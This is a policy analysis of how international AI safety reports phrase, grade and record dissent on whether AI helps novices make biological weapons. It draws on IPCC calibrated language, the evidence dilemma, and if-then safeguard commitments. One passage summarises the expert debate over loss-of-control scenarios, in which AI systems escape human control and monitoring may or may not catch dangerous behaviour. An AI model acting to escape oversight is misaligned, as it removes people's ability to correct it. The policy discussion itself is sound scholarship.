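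Real developers also combine several kinds of evidence, including written tests of biological knowledge, so nobody could work out a company's actual bound from the sentence in the panel's report. The phrase is still informative because written tests would make it easy to exclude a model that failed elementary biology questions, without recruiting any novices. Bengio and colleagues note that these were the first OpenAI systems to have the associated safeguards activated and the first Anthropic model released at its level of protection. The companies had apparently felt able to do without such measures before, which is some evidence that the models had become more capable, although it does not show how close they were to being useful to a novice who wanted to make a weapon.

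The panel could have made the sentence much more informative, at little risk, by stating how many people took part, how many succeeded, and what level of help the company was trying to exclude. An invented version might read: "None of 100 novices completed the proxy task, which excludes a success rate above about 3%, but the company had hoped to exclude 1%." None of these figures would help an attacker. If a company had not set a threshold or had refused to disclose its results, the panel could have reported that instead, which a government considering regulation would want to know.

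### How climate scientists grade their findings

The IPCC addresses this problem with what it calls calibrated language, which gives certain words fixed meanings so that a reader knows how sure the authors are and why. Mastrandrea and colleagues set out two measures, confidence and likelihood.

Chapter teams rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, considering its type, amount, quality and consistency. They rate agreement as low, medium or high. From these two ratings they can judge their confidence in the finding, on a five-step scale from "very low" to "very high". This confidence level is a judgement about how well founded the finding is, not a probability.

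Likelihood terms express probability. "Likely" means a chance of at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90%, and "exceptionally unlikely" no more than 1%. Authors can base these terms on data, models or a structured survey of experts, but they should already have high confidence in the estimate. "About as likely as not" means a chance between 33% and 66%, and Mastrandrea and colleagues forbid authors to use it to mean that they don't know.

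The guidance also covers cases where very little is known. If scientists poorly understand the processes behind something, or cannot measure it, authors should rate the evidence and agreement and explain what the answer depends on, without assigning a level of confidence. If they know the direction of an effect but not its size, they should state their confidence in the direction where they can. In every case they should provide a "traceable account", a passage in the full chapter explaining how they arrived at the rating. They should also avoid findings so general that they "lose substantive meaning".

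Neither AI panel grades its biological findings in this way. The UK government's rules for the International AI Safety Report require its authors to state clearly where experts agree, explain disagreements and acknowledge the limits of the evidence, but don't provide a scale for doing so. In the biological section, Bengio and colleagues write that using AI to improve pathogen detection and drug development is "likely a key mitigation strategy", and that better biosecurity can "probably" reduce the risk. They define neither word there, so readers cannot tell whether "likely" means 55% or 95%.

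The United Nations report has no such scale either. The closest equivalent is in the introduction to its list of evidence gaps, where the Panel says that it "cannot yet draw confident scientific conclusions". But the entry on biological misuse opens with "Studies show", which is very confident wording. It is unclear whether the lack of confidence applies to the whole entry or only to the extent of the risk. The executive summary is more tentative, saying only that advanced abilities "may allow" novices to misuse AI in biotechnology and several other fields. With a common scale, the Panel would have had to decide which level of confidence it meant.

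### Whether the AI panels should adopt a scale

The best argument for grading the biological findings is that grades would distinguish thin evidence from disagreement among experts, whereas "remains unclear" could mean either. A minister who read "limited evidence, high agreement" would know that experts share a view but have little evidence for it. "Medium evidence, low agreement" would mean that they have read the same studies and drawn different conclusions.

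Grading would also force the authors to split sentences that make several claims. When one finding depends on another, Mastrandrea and colleagues recommend assessing the certainty of each separately. Whether AI helps a novice build a weapon depends on whether the model gives correct advice, whether the novice can follow it, and whether the novice can obtain the materials. Readers can't tell from a single "could" that researchers know far more about the first of these than about the others.

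An outsider could attempt a rough grading from what Bengio and colleagues report. The claim that leading models match experts on many relevant written tests might get "medium evidence, high agreement". The scores are consistent, but the chart of them relies on publications by three developers, and Mastrandrea and colleagues reserve the highest rating mainly for several independent lines of good evidence. The claim that models without safeguards help novices with proxy tasks might get "limited evidence, medium agreement", because the newest trial found a substantial effect and earlier ones did not. "Limited evidence, low agreement" seems about right for the claim that those models would enable a novice to finish a weapon. Specialists might change some of these ratings, but explicit ratings would give them something specific to dispute.

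Both panels use numbers on other subjects. The 2026 edition includes forecasts of AI capabilities that its authors developed with the Forecasting Research Institute, which specialises in structured predictions. In its economics pages, the United Nations report cites a survey whose median forecast was that AI would add about 1.2% a year to a standard measure of US productivity by 2030. The panels could presumably cite or commission a similar survey on biology.

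The likelihood scale would be much harder to justify than the confidence scale. Climate scientists can test their models against a long series of observations, but there is no comparable record of AI-assisted biological attacks. The chance of an attack also depends on what a few people decide to do and how governments respond. Surveying experts would produce a number, but they, like the panel, would lack trial results and access to classified files. Officials might also quote the number for years without mentioning where it came from.

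The likelihood terms are also too coarse for rare disasters. "Exceptionally unlikely" means anything from zero to 1%, so it covers both a one-in-a-hundred and a one-in-a-million chance of a catastrophic attack in a given year, which governments ought to respond to very differently. Mastrandrea and colleagues partly address this problem by asking authors to pay particular attention to unlikely outcomes with severe effects, and to describe them in words where they cannot give numbers.

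Another objection is that a grade can go out of date and still look authoritative. "Limited evidence of help to novices" might be accurate when the panel finishes its text and wrong six months later, after a new model or a better trial. Readers might also take "low confidence" to mean that the danger is low. The Federation of American Scientists report warns against overconfidence in both directions: impressive answers from a model may not lead to real-world capability, but today's practical obstacles may not last. A panel could reduce the problem by dating each grade and naming the generation of models it covers. The existing vague wording also goes out of date, and it is harder to correct because nobody can say exactly when it stopped being true.

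Secrecy is the most serious difficulty. A traceable account is supposed to explain what the evidence was and why the authors trusted it, but on biological weapons a full explanation might reveal dangerous information. Some participants at the Washington meeting suggested publishing general findings and sharing the sensitive details with selected people through protected channels. A panel could likewise publish its ratings and keep part of the reasoning confidential. Outsiders would then have to trust ratings they could not fully check, as they already do with the ungraded sentences.

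The panel could also mark a finding when supporting details have been withheld. Under the UK government's rules, the authors are not asked to tell readers when confidentiality has affected a particular finding. A warning attached to one laboratory step might show an attacker where to look. A general statement at the start of the section, such as "Two developers did not disclose their full results", would carry much less risk.

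The IPCC's experience suggests that a panel can adopt part of the system. In its 2007 assessment, the working group that studies how to reduce emissions used only the terms for evidence and agreement, partly because of the nature of the disciplines it covers. The AI panels could reasonably do the same for biology. They could rate evidence and agreement for each claim, give the numerical results of any tests they cite, and leave out a probability of attack until they have a sound basis for one. This would probably be required anyway under the IPCC's guidance, under which authors should not assign confidence to something that nobody understands well or can measure.

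## Recording disagreement among authors and governments

Suppose ten biologists on a panel disagree about how much a chatbot could help a novice make a biological weapon. Six think almost every beginner will fail at obtaining materials or doing the laboratory work, whatever a chatbot tells them. The other four think good advice is already making the laboratory work much easier. Further discussion changes nobody's mind, but the panel still has to publish a finding. The wording of that finding will determine whether a minister learns that there were two opinions, how far apart they were, and why people held them.

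### What a reader can recover

The panel has at least six options, some of which it can combine.

| What the panel does | What it might print | What a reader can recover |
|---|---|---|
| Names the camps | "Most of us expect practical obstacles to stop nearly all novices. Others think AI advice is weakening those obstacles." | The positions, the reasons and perhaps the size of each camp |
| Prints a range | "Our estimates of the share of novices who would succeed run from 0.01% to 5%." | How far apart the experts are, but not why |
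| Adds a signed minority statement | The majority's finding, then a page signed by the other four | Who dissents, on which point and for what reasons |
| Uses a general disclaimer | "Not every author agrees with every statement." | That somebody may disagree with something |
| Narrows the claim | "AI may help some novices with some tasks." | Only what all ten accept |
| Drops the subject | Nothing | Nothing, unless an earlier edition covered it |

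The reasons for a disagreement are usually the most useful part to record. If a report says that the majority relies mainly on the difficulty of obtaining materials, a minister can see that weaker checks by suppliers would undermine the majority's argument. A range of estimates alone does not show this, and a single outlier may have set either end of it.

Narrowing the claim is harder to detect because the result looks like ordinary scientific caution. Dropping a subject is even harder to detect, although readers can compare editions. For example, Bengio and colleagues left out bias and privacy when they narrowed the scope of the 2026 edition, but nothing suggests that they had disagreed about these subjects. Still, authors who want agreement have a reason to cover less, because a wider scope creates "more surface area for disagreement", as Pouget and colleagues point out.

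### Who may dissent

In its rules for the International AI Safety Report, the UK government asks the authors to acknowledge "where and why there is disagreement in the wider expert community" and lets members of the Expert Advisory Panel record a dissent. Neither rule covers the authors' own disagreements, so a writer or senior adviser who rejects a sentence about biological weapons has no guaranteed place to say so. Instead, the report carries a disclaimer. In the UK government's interim edition of 2024, and again in January 2025, it stated that the report "does not represent the views of the Chair", of any individual contributor or of any supporting government. Taken literally, this would mean that Bengio, the Chair, disagreed with the report. In 2026 the authors changed the wording to "does not necessarily represent", which is more sensible but still does not show which sentences anyone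 disputes.

In the UK government's January 2025 edition, the contributors wrote that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major", repeating a statement from the interim edition. In the 2026 conclusion, Bengio and colleagues list disagreements about how quickly capabilities will improve, how severe the risks may become, and whether current safeguards will be adequate. They also report "a high degree of convergence" on the core findings that capabilities are improving faster than many experts expected, that evidence for several risks has grown substantially, and that risk management is improving but insufficient. None of these findings is specifically about biology, so the reported convergence doesn't show that the contributors agree about novices.

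In its disclaimer, the UN Panel describes the report's content as "a broad consensus among its members", although they need not endorse every point. The members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", presumably meaning "not unanimous".

Panel members can broadly agree with a report and still be deeply divided over one sentence. If the 40 members publish 100 findings and each member rejects five, every member accepts 95% of the report. Those 200 rejections could be spread evenly, with two members opposing each finding, or they could all fall on ten findings, with 20 members, half the Panel, opposing each. The disclaimer would be equally accurate in both cases, so a reader can't tell whether the finding on biological weapons has two opponents or 20.

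Disclaimers of this kind are normal when many people write together. The paper by Pouget and colleagues, which has 24 authors, includes one. A disclaimer can even make a report plainer, because without one the authors might publish only the sentences they all agreed with. But the UN Panel describes its mandate as documenting "international scientific consensus and disagreements", and a disclaimer doesn't identify any specific disagreement.

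### Loss of control and biology compared

The 2026 edition describes the dispute over "loss of control" well. Bengio and colleagues use the term for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is impossible or extremely costly. They begin the section on these scenarios by writing that expert opinion on their likelihood "varies greatly". Some experts find them implausible, while others think they are likely enough to deserve attention because the harm could be so severe.

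The main text adds each side's arguments. One camp considers outcomes as extreme as human extinction plausible. The other replies that AI systems will never develop the necessary capabilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour and prevent it. The authors cite six works for the first camp and four for the second. They attribute the dispute to different expectations about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and how people will deploy them, and organise the rest of the section around these questions.

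The biology section contains some of the material for a similar account but doesn't put it together. It mentions experts who think that practical barriers are still significant for novices. On a later page, it reports that improved capabilities have led some experts to argue that AI makes weapons development "somewhat easier" than internet access alone does. The section doesn't specify whether these experts disagree with each other or are the same people, who could hold both views because a task can become somewhat easier and remain very hard.

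They more directly describe one biological dispute, the "ongoing debate" over whether AI mainly helps experts or novices. They give each side half a sentence, with a single citation for both, and don't say who holds either position or why.

The biology section's opening summary doesn't mention disagreement. It reports "substantial uncertainty" about the practical risk and attributes this to material barriers and the difficulty of uplift studies. The UK government had promised that the interim edition would highlight areas of "uncertainty, consensus or dissent", so it evidently regarded uncertainty and dissent as distinct. By that standard, the 2026 biology section describes some of the disagreement and presents the rest as uncertainty. It meets the requirement to say where experts disagree better than the requirement to say why.

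A minister who reads only the executive summary will also miss the dispute over loss of control. Its short paragraphs on individual risks mention expert disagreement only about the labour market, where some economists expect new jobs to offset those lost and others expect widespread automation to reduce employment and wages significantly.

The UN Panel also records disagreement unevenly. In its list of evidence gaps, it explains that economic forecasts diverge because forecasters make different assumptions about how widely people will adopt AI and how many new tasks it will create. In a passage on elections, it notes that some experts see AI-enabled interference in recent cases and that others contest this. In the entry on biological misuse, it reports no opposing views and states only that the extent of the risk is not well understood.

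There may be good reasons for treating biology differently. The dispute over loss of control has been public for years, and Bengio is one of its best-known participants, so the authors had to present the opposing case carefully to avoid looking partisan. Biologists may also disagree less sharply. If one large trial would change most of their minds, "uncertainty" is a fair description of their disagreement. And publishing an expert's full reasons for thinking a particular obstacle is weak could be an information hazard.

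That last concern would not prevent a general account. The authors could have written something like: "Experts disagree about how much AI increases the number of people able to make a biological weapon. Some think the increase is small because the main obstacles are materials and practice. Others think it is larger because AI can now supply some of the judgement that used to come from practice. They also disagree about how well success at harmless tasks predicts success at dangerous ones." This would not help an attacker, and a minister could see from it which research could settle the argument.

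### The notes on record

The International AI Safety Report's nominees have used their right to record a dissent, but not on biology. The UK government's interim edition has a page headed "Differing views" with two entries, both from Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's nominee. In the first, he objected to the report's negative tone. He worried that the language could make the outlook for humanity seem bleak "no matter what steps are taken", which might weaken the report's influence on policymakers.

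In the second note, Seoighe asked for future editions to assess the effects of generative AI on information, education and democratic processes and discuss regulations that could reduce the harm. Seoighe also called the lack of attention to human rights assessments before deployment "a significant omission".

These notes are brief, but they show how useful a signed dissent can be, because anyone can compare Seoighe's requests with later editions. For example, the 2026 edition refers readers to other assessments for broader concerns such as human rights. Nobody outside the process could have followed up Seoighe's objection if it had been recorded only by softening an adjective in the text.

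The January 2025 edition has no section for differing views, although the UK government says its authors followed the agreed procedures, which included the right to record such views. The 2026 edition has no such section either, and its pages on biological and chemical risks carry no dissenting footnote. Neither the 2024 page of differing views nor the 2026 biology section records a nominee's objection to the biological finding. Perhaps none of the nominees had a serious objection. There may also be other reasons, since many of them are not biologists and an official might prefer to settle a disagreement about weapons in private.

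### The American absence

A government can also dissent by leaving. The 2024 and 2025 editions both list Saif Khan of the US Department of Commerce on the Expert Advisory Panel. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) names 29 nominating countries, all of which had also nominated someone for the 2025 edition. The United States is the only country from the 2025 list that is missing. The 2026 report also gives the total number of nominating countries as 29, so the United States was not left off the list by accident.

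When the report came out, Bengio confirmed that the United States had commented on earlier versions but declined to sign the final one. The Department of Commerce did not respond to a journalist's request for an explanation, so it is unclear whether the US government disliked something in the text or did not want its name on an international report.

The circumstances favour the second explanation. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told other governments that the AI future would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety", as Axios (2025) reported. The United States also refused to sign the summit's declaration calling for inclusive, ethical and safe AI, according to Gizmodo's *JD Vance Tells World to Shove It*. In January 2026, it left the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement. But the United Kingdom also declined to sign the declaration, and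 it still provides most of the AI report's secretariat.

The United States opposed the UN Panel more openly. The General Assembly appointed the 40 members in February 2026 by a vote of 117 to 2, according to the Associated Press. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The US delegate argued that the Panel went beyond the UN's mandate. The Panel had not yet written anything, so the United States could not have been objecting to its statement on biological weapons. Two Americans, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, serve on the Panel in a personal capacity.

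The US government does not seem to doubt that AI could make biological weapons easier to build. In *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, the White House warned that AI could create new ways for malicious actors to make harmful pathogens and called for stronger screening of synthetic DNA orders. Bengio and colleagues wrote something similar seven months later. The American absence is therefore weak evidence of dissent on biology, and probably reflects a general dislike of international AI governance.

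The report still drew on American expertise without the nominee. The 2026 writers include researchers at Stanford, Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and several American companies reviewed the text. Uma Kalkar, who helps to run international events on AI, described a similar pattern to Axios in September 2025, saying that Americans came but that there was "not necessarily always government presence".

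Even so, the absence of a US nominee matters for the biological finding. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whose tests support the statement about novices, are all American or American-owned. The US government is well placed to know whether unpublished or classified results contradict the public ones. A nominee could have warned the authors that a sentence was too strong or too weak, even without being able to disclose such results.

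A government that leaves the Expert Advisory Panel gives up its right to a dissenting note. As a result, readers know what Ireland disliked about the interim edition but can only guess at the objections of the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based.

A formal vote on the text would at least have shown how many governments objected. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) proposed that the UN Panel have a council of states, which would have voted on the final report if it could not reach consensus. Readers would have learned more about the extent of disagreement from a tally of, say, 30 to 10 than from the words "broad consensus", though they would not have learned the reasons for it.

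### Whether consensus hides the extremes

Climate scientists have argued for years about whether seeking consensus makes their assessments too mild. In *The Limits of Consensus* (2007), Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues criticised how the IPCC had handled sea-level rise. The IPCC's 2007 assessment projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. This range left out rapid future changes in ice-sheet flow, because scientists did not understand them well enough to model them.

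The IPCC disclosed the omission and added that "larger values cannot be excluded", which is very close to the AI companies' phrase about novices. But the numbers were much easier to remember than the caveat. The previous assessment's range had gone up to 88 centimetres, so a casual reader could have concluded that the danger was shrinking. Oppenheimer and colleagues argued that the drive for consensus often leads authors to set aside this kind of uncertainty. They wanted assessments to explore extreme possibilities more fully, and to give observations, theory and evidence from past climates about as much weight as computer models.

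In *Climate Change Prediction* (2013), Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues reviewed cases in which scientists had underpredicted the effects of warming, and proposed that scientists tend towards "erring on the side of least drama". They suggested that scientific norms of restraint and moderation lead scientists to demand more evidence for an alarming claim than for a reassuring one. On this account, a panel could be too cautious even if no government saw a draft.

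Oppenheimer and colleagues worried that the published range is too narrow, while Brysse and colleagues worried that the whole estimate is too low. A range that is too narrow matters a great deal when the harm could be catastrophic. Suppose eight experts put the chance of a disaster at 2%, one at almost zero and one at 20%. A panel seeking consensus might print "about 2%". The average of the ten estimates is 3.6%, and the highest estimate contributes more than half of it. The consensus figure would therefore seriously mislead a minister who gave all ten experts equal weight.

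Defenders of consensus can reply that an extreme estimate is often extreme because it is wrong, and that filtering out weak claims is part of an assessment's purpose. The IPCC's 2007 assessment also contained a well-known overstatement, that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. Brysse and colleagues acknowledge some overpredictions, though they found them less common than underpredictions.

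Predictions of temperature have done fairly well, too. Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020), compared 17 older projections of global temperature with what happened. Ten were consistent with the observations, and 14 were after the researchers allowed for differences between the assumed and actual drivers of warming, such as emissions. But these projections came from individual models, and nobody had to negotiate their wording.

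A panel can also keep its consensus range and still report the extremes. In 2021 the IPCC gave a main range for sea-level rise, then added separately that it could not rule out a rise approaching two metres by 2100 under very high emissions. It explained that this possibility depended on poorly understood ice-sheet processes.

Only part of this evidence applies to AI and biological weapons. The concern about narrow ranges applies fairly well, because it depends on how groups write and not on the subject. If ten authors can publish only what they all accept, they will tend to leave out the views of both the biologist who thinks AI adds practically nothing and the one who thinks it is already dangerous.

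The claim that scientists underestimate risks is much harder to apply to AI and biological weapons. Tide gauges eventually show whether a forecast of sea level was too low, but an AI-assisted biological attack may never happen, and its absence would be consistent with either a tiny risk or a moderate one and good luck. The panels' authors may also lean toward overestimating. Brysse and colleagues described a profession that rewards restraint, whereas some leading figures on both AI panels are known for their warnings. Tucker and colleagues complained that the UN Panel gave catastrophic risk too much prominence.

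AI experts have sometimes underestimated the technology. In a note added to the UK government's January 2025 edition, Bengio described new results from OpenAI's o3 model, including a breakthrough on an abstract reasoning test that many experts, including him, had until recently thought out of reach. The writers had finished their text only weeks earlier. But this mistake was about capabilities, and the same experts could underestimate a model's test scores while overestimating what a novice could do with its advice.

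### What a signed dissent can add

The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, also aim for consensus, but they allow a committee member who cannot accept a report to attach a signed dissent. A good example comes from a committee on low doses of radiation, which published its third major report in 1980. Researchers could measure how many cancers followed high doses, but they had to infer the effect of low doses, just as AI researchers must infer weapons risks from proxy tasks.

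The result depended on the formula used for the inference. If the risk is proportional to the dose, a tenth of the dose causes a tenth of the cancers. If it is proportional to the square of the dose, a tenth of the dose causes a hundredth. The majority chose a formula that combined the two. Edward Radford, who chaired the committee, and Harald Rossi both dissented. Radford preferred the first formula and thought the majority's estimates were too low, while Rossi preferred the second and thought they were too high.

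An official who read the majority's report and both dissents could see the majority's estimate, reasoned arguments for a higher and a lower one, and the assumption that separated them. A statement that the effects of low doses "remain unclear" would have been true but would have left all of this out. With the two dissents recorded, the majority could also publish definite numbers without having to satisfy its most determined critics.

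A signed dissent can give one person's opinion the same prominence as the judgement of 39 colleagues, and a government or company could quote the dissent and ignore the finding. If government nominees sign dissents, some dissents will be political. In biology, a panel member who believes that the panel has underestimated the risk may also be unable to explain why without revealing dangerous information, such as the step at which AI helps most.

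A panel could limit these problems by keeping dissents short, stating how many authors support each one, and checking them for information hazards like the rest of the report. The International AI Safety Report would mainly need to give its writers and senior advisers the right to record dissent that government nominees already have. The UN Panel's members could agree to do the same. A dissenting biologist could write, for instance, "I think the finding overstates the risk, because it relies too heavily on written tests." Someone with sensitive evidence could state only whether the finding overstates or understates the risk, and offer governments a private briefing.

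## The "evidence dilemma": advising governments before the evidence is in

Governments often have to decide what to do about AI and biological weapons while their scientific advisers still disagree. Both panels call this the "evidence dilemma". If a government acts on weak evidence, its measures may do little good, but if it waits for strong evidence, it may act too late to prevent the harm.

### The phrase in three reports

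The January 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, published by the UK government, attributes the dilemma to the speed and unpredictability of AI progress. Its example is students using AI to cheat, which went from negligible to widespread within a year. The report explains that the faster a risk emerges, the harder it is to manage by reacting and the more valuable it is to prepare. But a government with incomplete evidence cannot know whether the risk will emerge at all, or whether it already has.

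Cheating is an easy case in one respect, because schools can see it happening and change their exams. A biological attack would be much rarer and much harder to put right.

Bengio and colleagues made the dilemma more central in February 2026. They wrote that their report aimed to help policymakers navigate it, and they focused on emerging risks partly because the dilemma is worst where scientific understanding is thinnest. They also took the danger of acting early more seriously, warning that a premature measure might be "ineffective or even harmful", rather than "ineffective or unnecessary" as in 2025, and that governments might entrench it.

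The 2026 report also traces the dilemma to gaps in the science and to information that AI companies have but do not disclose. Governments can do more about the undisclosed information than about the scientific gaps, because they can order companies to hand over test results.

In the executive summary of its July 2026 report, the UN Panel stressed only the danger of delay. It wrote that governments need evidence for important decisions but may get it only when it is "too late to make them". A later chapter mentions deciding with "insufficient scientific grounding", which is a difficulty but not in itself a harm. A reader of only the summary could easily conclude that acting early carries no risk.

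The Panel was more optimistic in the body of the report. After listing ways to measure AI systems better, such as setting them practical tasks, examining their inner workings and monitoring them after release, it called the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable". These methods would only partly help with biology, because better tests of a model would not show how often a lack of materials or laboratory skill stops a novice, and developers can do little to monitor a biological tool that people download and run privately.

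### Collingridge and the precautionary principle

The problem is older than AI. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described a "dilemma of control". Early in a technology's life, governments can change its course quite easily but do not know which changes it needs. By the time the harm is obvious, so many people and businesses depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

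Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve this. He advised governments to favour decisions they could correct quickly and cheaply. The panels' short statements of the evidence dilemma omit this advice, although it is probably the most useful part of his argument.

Policies, like technologies, can become entrenched. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) warned that early choices by designers and policymakers can constrain later ones for a long time, citing the development of the internet as an example. It concluded that early choices deserve particular care, which is a reason both to get involved early and to avoid mistakes.

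In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments adopted a precautionary approach, agreeing that a lack of full scientific certainty should not be a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental damage that might be serious or irreversible. They did not specify how much evidence is enough to justify acting. A stricter version of this approach requires developers to show that a product is safe before releasing it.

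The UK government's January 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report noted that some AI risk management frameworks trigger safeguards when new evidence of risk appears, while others require evidence of safety before a release. The two approaches should lead to much the same decisions when the evidence is good, but when there is none, only the first lets the developer go ahead. Good studies are so rare in biology that the choice of approach would by itself decide many cases.

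The precautionary principle can be used to support opposite policies. Restricting a biological AI tool may prevent an attack, but it may also delay a vaccine against a natural pandemic, and the harm from that delay would be serious and irreversible too.

### A two-year example

A simple calculation shows when waiting makes sense. The figures are invented and are not estimates of the real risk.

In a hypothetical case, a harmful event would cost 1,000 units. A safeguard costs 5 units a year and halves the chance of the event. The government does not know whether the yearly chance of the event is 5% or 0.1%, but its advisers put the probability of the higher figure at 0.2. A study due in one year will show which figure is right.

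If the risk is 5%, the safeguard prevents an expected loss of 0.5 × 5% × 1,000 = 25 a year, so the government gains 20 a year after paying for it. If the risk is 0.1%, the safeguard prevents a loss of only 0.5, so the government loses 4.5 a year. The government weights the two outcomes by their probabilities, 0.2 and 0.8, to get the expected gain over two years.

| Policy | Gain if the risk is 5% | Gain if the risk is 0.1% | Expected gain |
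|---|---|---|---|
| Use the safeguard for both years regardless | 40 | −9 | 0.8 |
| Wait for the study, then use the safeguard only if the risk is 5% | 20 | 0 | 4 |
| Use the safeguard now and stop if the risk is 0.1% | 40 | −4.5 | 4.4 |

Waiting is five times as good as using the safeguard for both years whatever the study finds, because the study will probably show that the safeguard is a waste of money. The government does slightly better still if it acts now and can stop, because it gets the first year's protection, worth 0.4 on average, and still benefits from the study in the second year.

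This result depends on the government being able to withdraw the safeguard. If it could not, it would have to choose between 0.8 and 4, and it should wait. Waiting would also be the best policy if dismantling the safeguard cost more than 0.5, a tenth of what it costs to run for a year.

A delay that the government cannot make up for later has the opposite effect. If the safeguard works only when introduced in the first year, waiting gains nothing, and even a permanent safeguard is better than waiting at 0.8. A slow legislature can cause the same problem. Bengio and colleagues point out that major laws typically take years to draft, negotiate and put into effect, while the best AI systems improve from month to month. If this government needed a year to pass a law after reading the study, the two years would end before the safeguard began.

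The size of the harm matters too. If the event cost 10,000 instead of 1,000, the safeguard would break even at the lower risk and gain 245 a year at the higher one. Waiting would then give up half of an expected gain of 98. People who imagine a pandemic will therefore accept weaker evidence than people who imagine a small, contained attack, even if they agree about the probabilities.

The advisers' estimate matters just as much. If they put the probability of the higher risk at 0.1 instead of 0.2, acting now would gain almost nothing, even with the freedom to stop, and waiting would gain 2. Neither panel has published an estimate of this kind for biological weapons.

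### When the best evidence would be an attack

The example assumes that researchers can run a decisive study. But real studies of biological risk use small groups and harmless proxy tasks, so they may miss a danger. If the study in the example had only a 50% chance of detecting the higher risk, waiting would gain 2 instead of 4, and acting now with the freedom to stop would gain 2.4.

The clearest evidence about biological weapons would be an attack, so a government that only watched for attacks would learn very little until one happened. On the same figures, a year without an attack should lower the probability of the higher risk only from 20% to about 19%, because even at the higher risk 95% of years would pass without one. After ten such years, the probability would still be about 13%. A single attack would raise it to about 93%, but only after the loss the government wanted to prevent.

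A record without accidents can also make people overconfident. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger. Its nine successful launches contributed to engineers neglecting safety warnings before the tenth, in 1986, when the shuttle exploded.

Cybersecurity researchers are in a better position because they can often demonstrate a danger without causing harm. In its July report, the United Nations described how AI models found many previously unknown software flaws in a few weeks of testing in 2026, including one that had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. The developers restricted access to these models, and defenders could use the discoveries to repair the software. A comparably direct demonstration in biology would require making a dangerous agent.

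Some of the delay in biology can no longer be made up for, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. Bengio and colleagues cite a study which found that 23% of the highest-performing biological AI tools had high potential for misuse, and that 61.5% of those were fully open source. Another study found that only 3% of 375 biological tools had any safeguards.

The case for early action therefore depends on the system. A company that runs a chatbot on its own computers can add a filter later if evidence of danger grows, although it cannot undo any help the model has already given. A developer who publishes a model's weights loses that option. Withholding the weights for a year is much easier to reverse, because the developer can publish them later, but scientists cannot use the model in the meantime.

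### What developers did in 2025

AI companies had to make a similar choice before governments did. The International AI Safety Report, published by the UK government in January 2025, said that one major company had raised its assessment of its best model's biological risk from "low" to "medium". Later that year, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all released models with extra safeguards, although none had shown that its model would enable a novice to make a weapon.

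The safeguards included filters that block users' requests and model answers related to developing weapons. OpenAI's framework also requires security controls for a model at this level. The companies continued to sell the models, so they chose something close to the third policy in the example, which is to take a precaution now and drop it if better evidence shows it is unnecessary.

A filter is relatively easy to remove, but it has drawbacks. It may refuse legitimate questions from biologists, and a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful competitor. The benefit is harder to estimate. Bengio and colleagues found limited evidence of how well AI risk management works in practice, so nobody can say whether these filters halve the risk, as in the example, or reduce it only slightly. The filters also don't affect someone who uses an open-weight model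 instead.

The companies' decisions give governments some evidence that precautions of this kind are affordable. They are much weaker evidence about the size of the risk, since a company may also want to protect its reputation or avoid regulation. The decisions were also voluntary, and the United Nations report notes that developers set their own risk thresholds, without standardised tests or external verification.

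### If-then commitments

The companies had written down in advance much of what they would do. They did this through if-then commitments, in which a developer promises to apply certain safeguards if a test shows that a model has reached a certain level of capability. For example, a developer might promise to improve its security, restrict access and monitor use in real time if a model can meaningfully help novices to create and use biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated documents with plans of this general kind in 2025.

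The main advantage is speed. People can argue about the threshold before they know whose product it will delay, and they don't have to start the argument again when a worrying result comes in. A government could do the same by passing a law that takes effect only if a study finds a high risk. In the two-year example, such a law would let even a slow legislature gain the 4 units from waiting.

Companies commit to quite different responses when a model reaches a given risk level. OpenAI requires safeguards and security controls for a model rated "High", while Meta prohibits the release of a model with that rating. A panel that reported only a "High" rating would therefore leave out most of what a minister needs to know. The companies also differ in how often they test and how large a safety margin they leave. Google DeepMind uses early warning tests with separate alert thresholds so that it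 can prepare before a model becomes dangerous.

The "if" is more difficult. A test can show that a model is dangerous, show that it is safe enough, or fail to settle the matter. A simple if-then rule covers only the first two results, and in 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic got the third. They applied the safeguards anyway, so in practice their rule was closer to applying safeguards whenever they could not rule out the danger.

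The difference affects how well companies test. A company can avoid safeguards by testing badly if the rule requires them only when a test shows danger, but it has to test well to avoid them if the rule requires them unless a test shows safety. A government that wants better evidence has good reason to prefer the second rule, although that rule would sometimes impose safeguards on harmless models.

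This invented rule covers all three results: "If independent trials show that a model at least doubles novices' success at an agreed proxy task, its developer may not publish the weights. If nobody has completed such a trial, the same restriction applies for one year. If the trials show a smaller effect, the restriction ends." Scientists would still have to agree on the task, and politicians on the threshold. But a developer would know what evidence to produce, and the government could not postpone its decision indefinitely by asking for more research.

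### How much evidence to demand

In 2024, California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which would have imposed safety requirements on developers of the most expensive AI models. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress opposed it, writing that there was "little scientific evidence" of advanced models causing mass casualties or creating harmful weapons. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science".

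Bommasani and 16 co-authors took a more moderate position that year in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*. They argued that the risks used to justify "highly committal" policies should meet a high standard of evidence. This fits the two-year example, in which a government that cannot withdraw a safeguard is better off waiting for the study.

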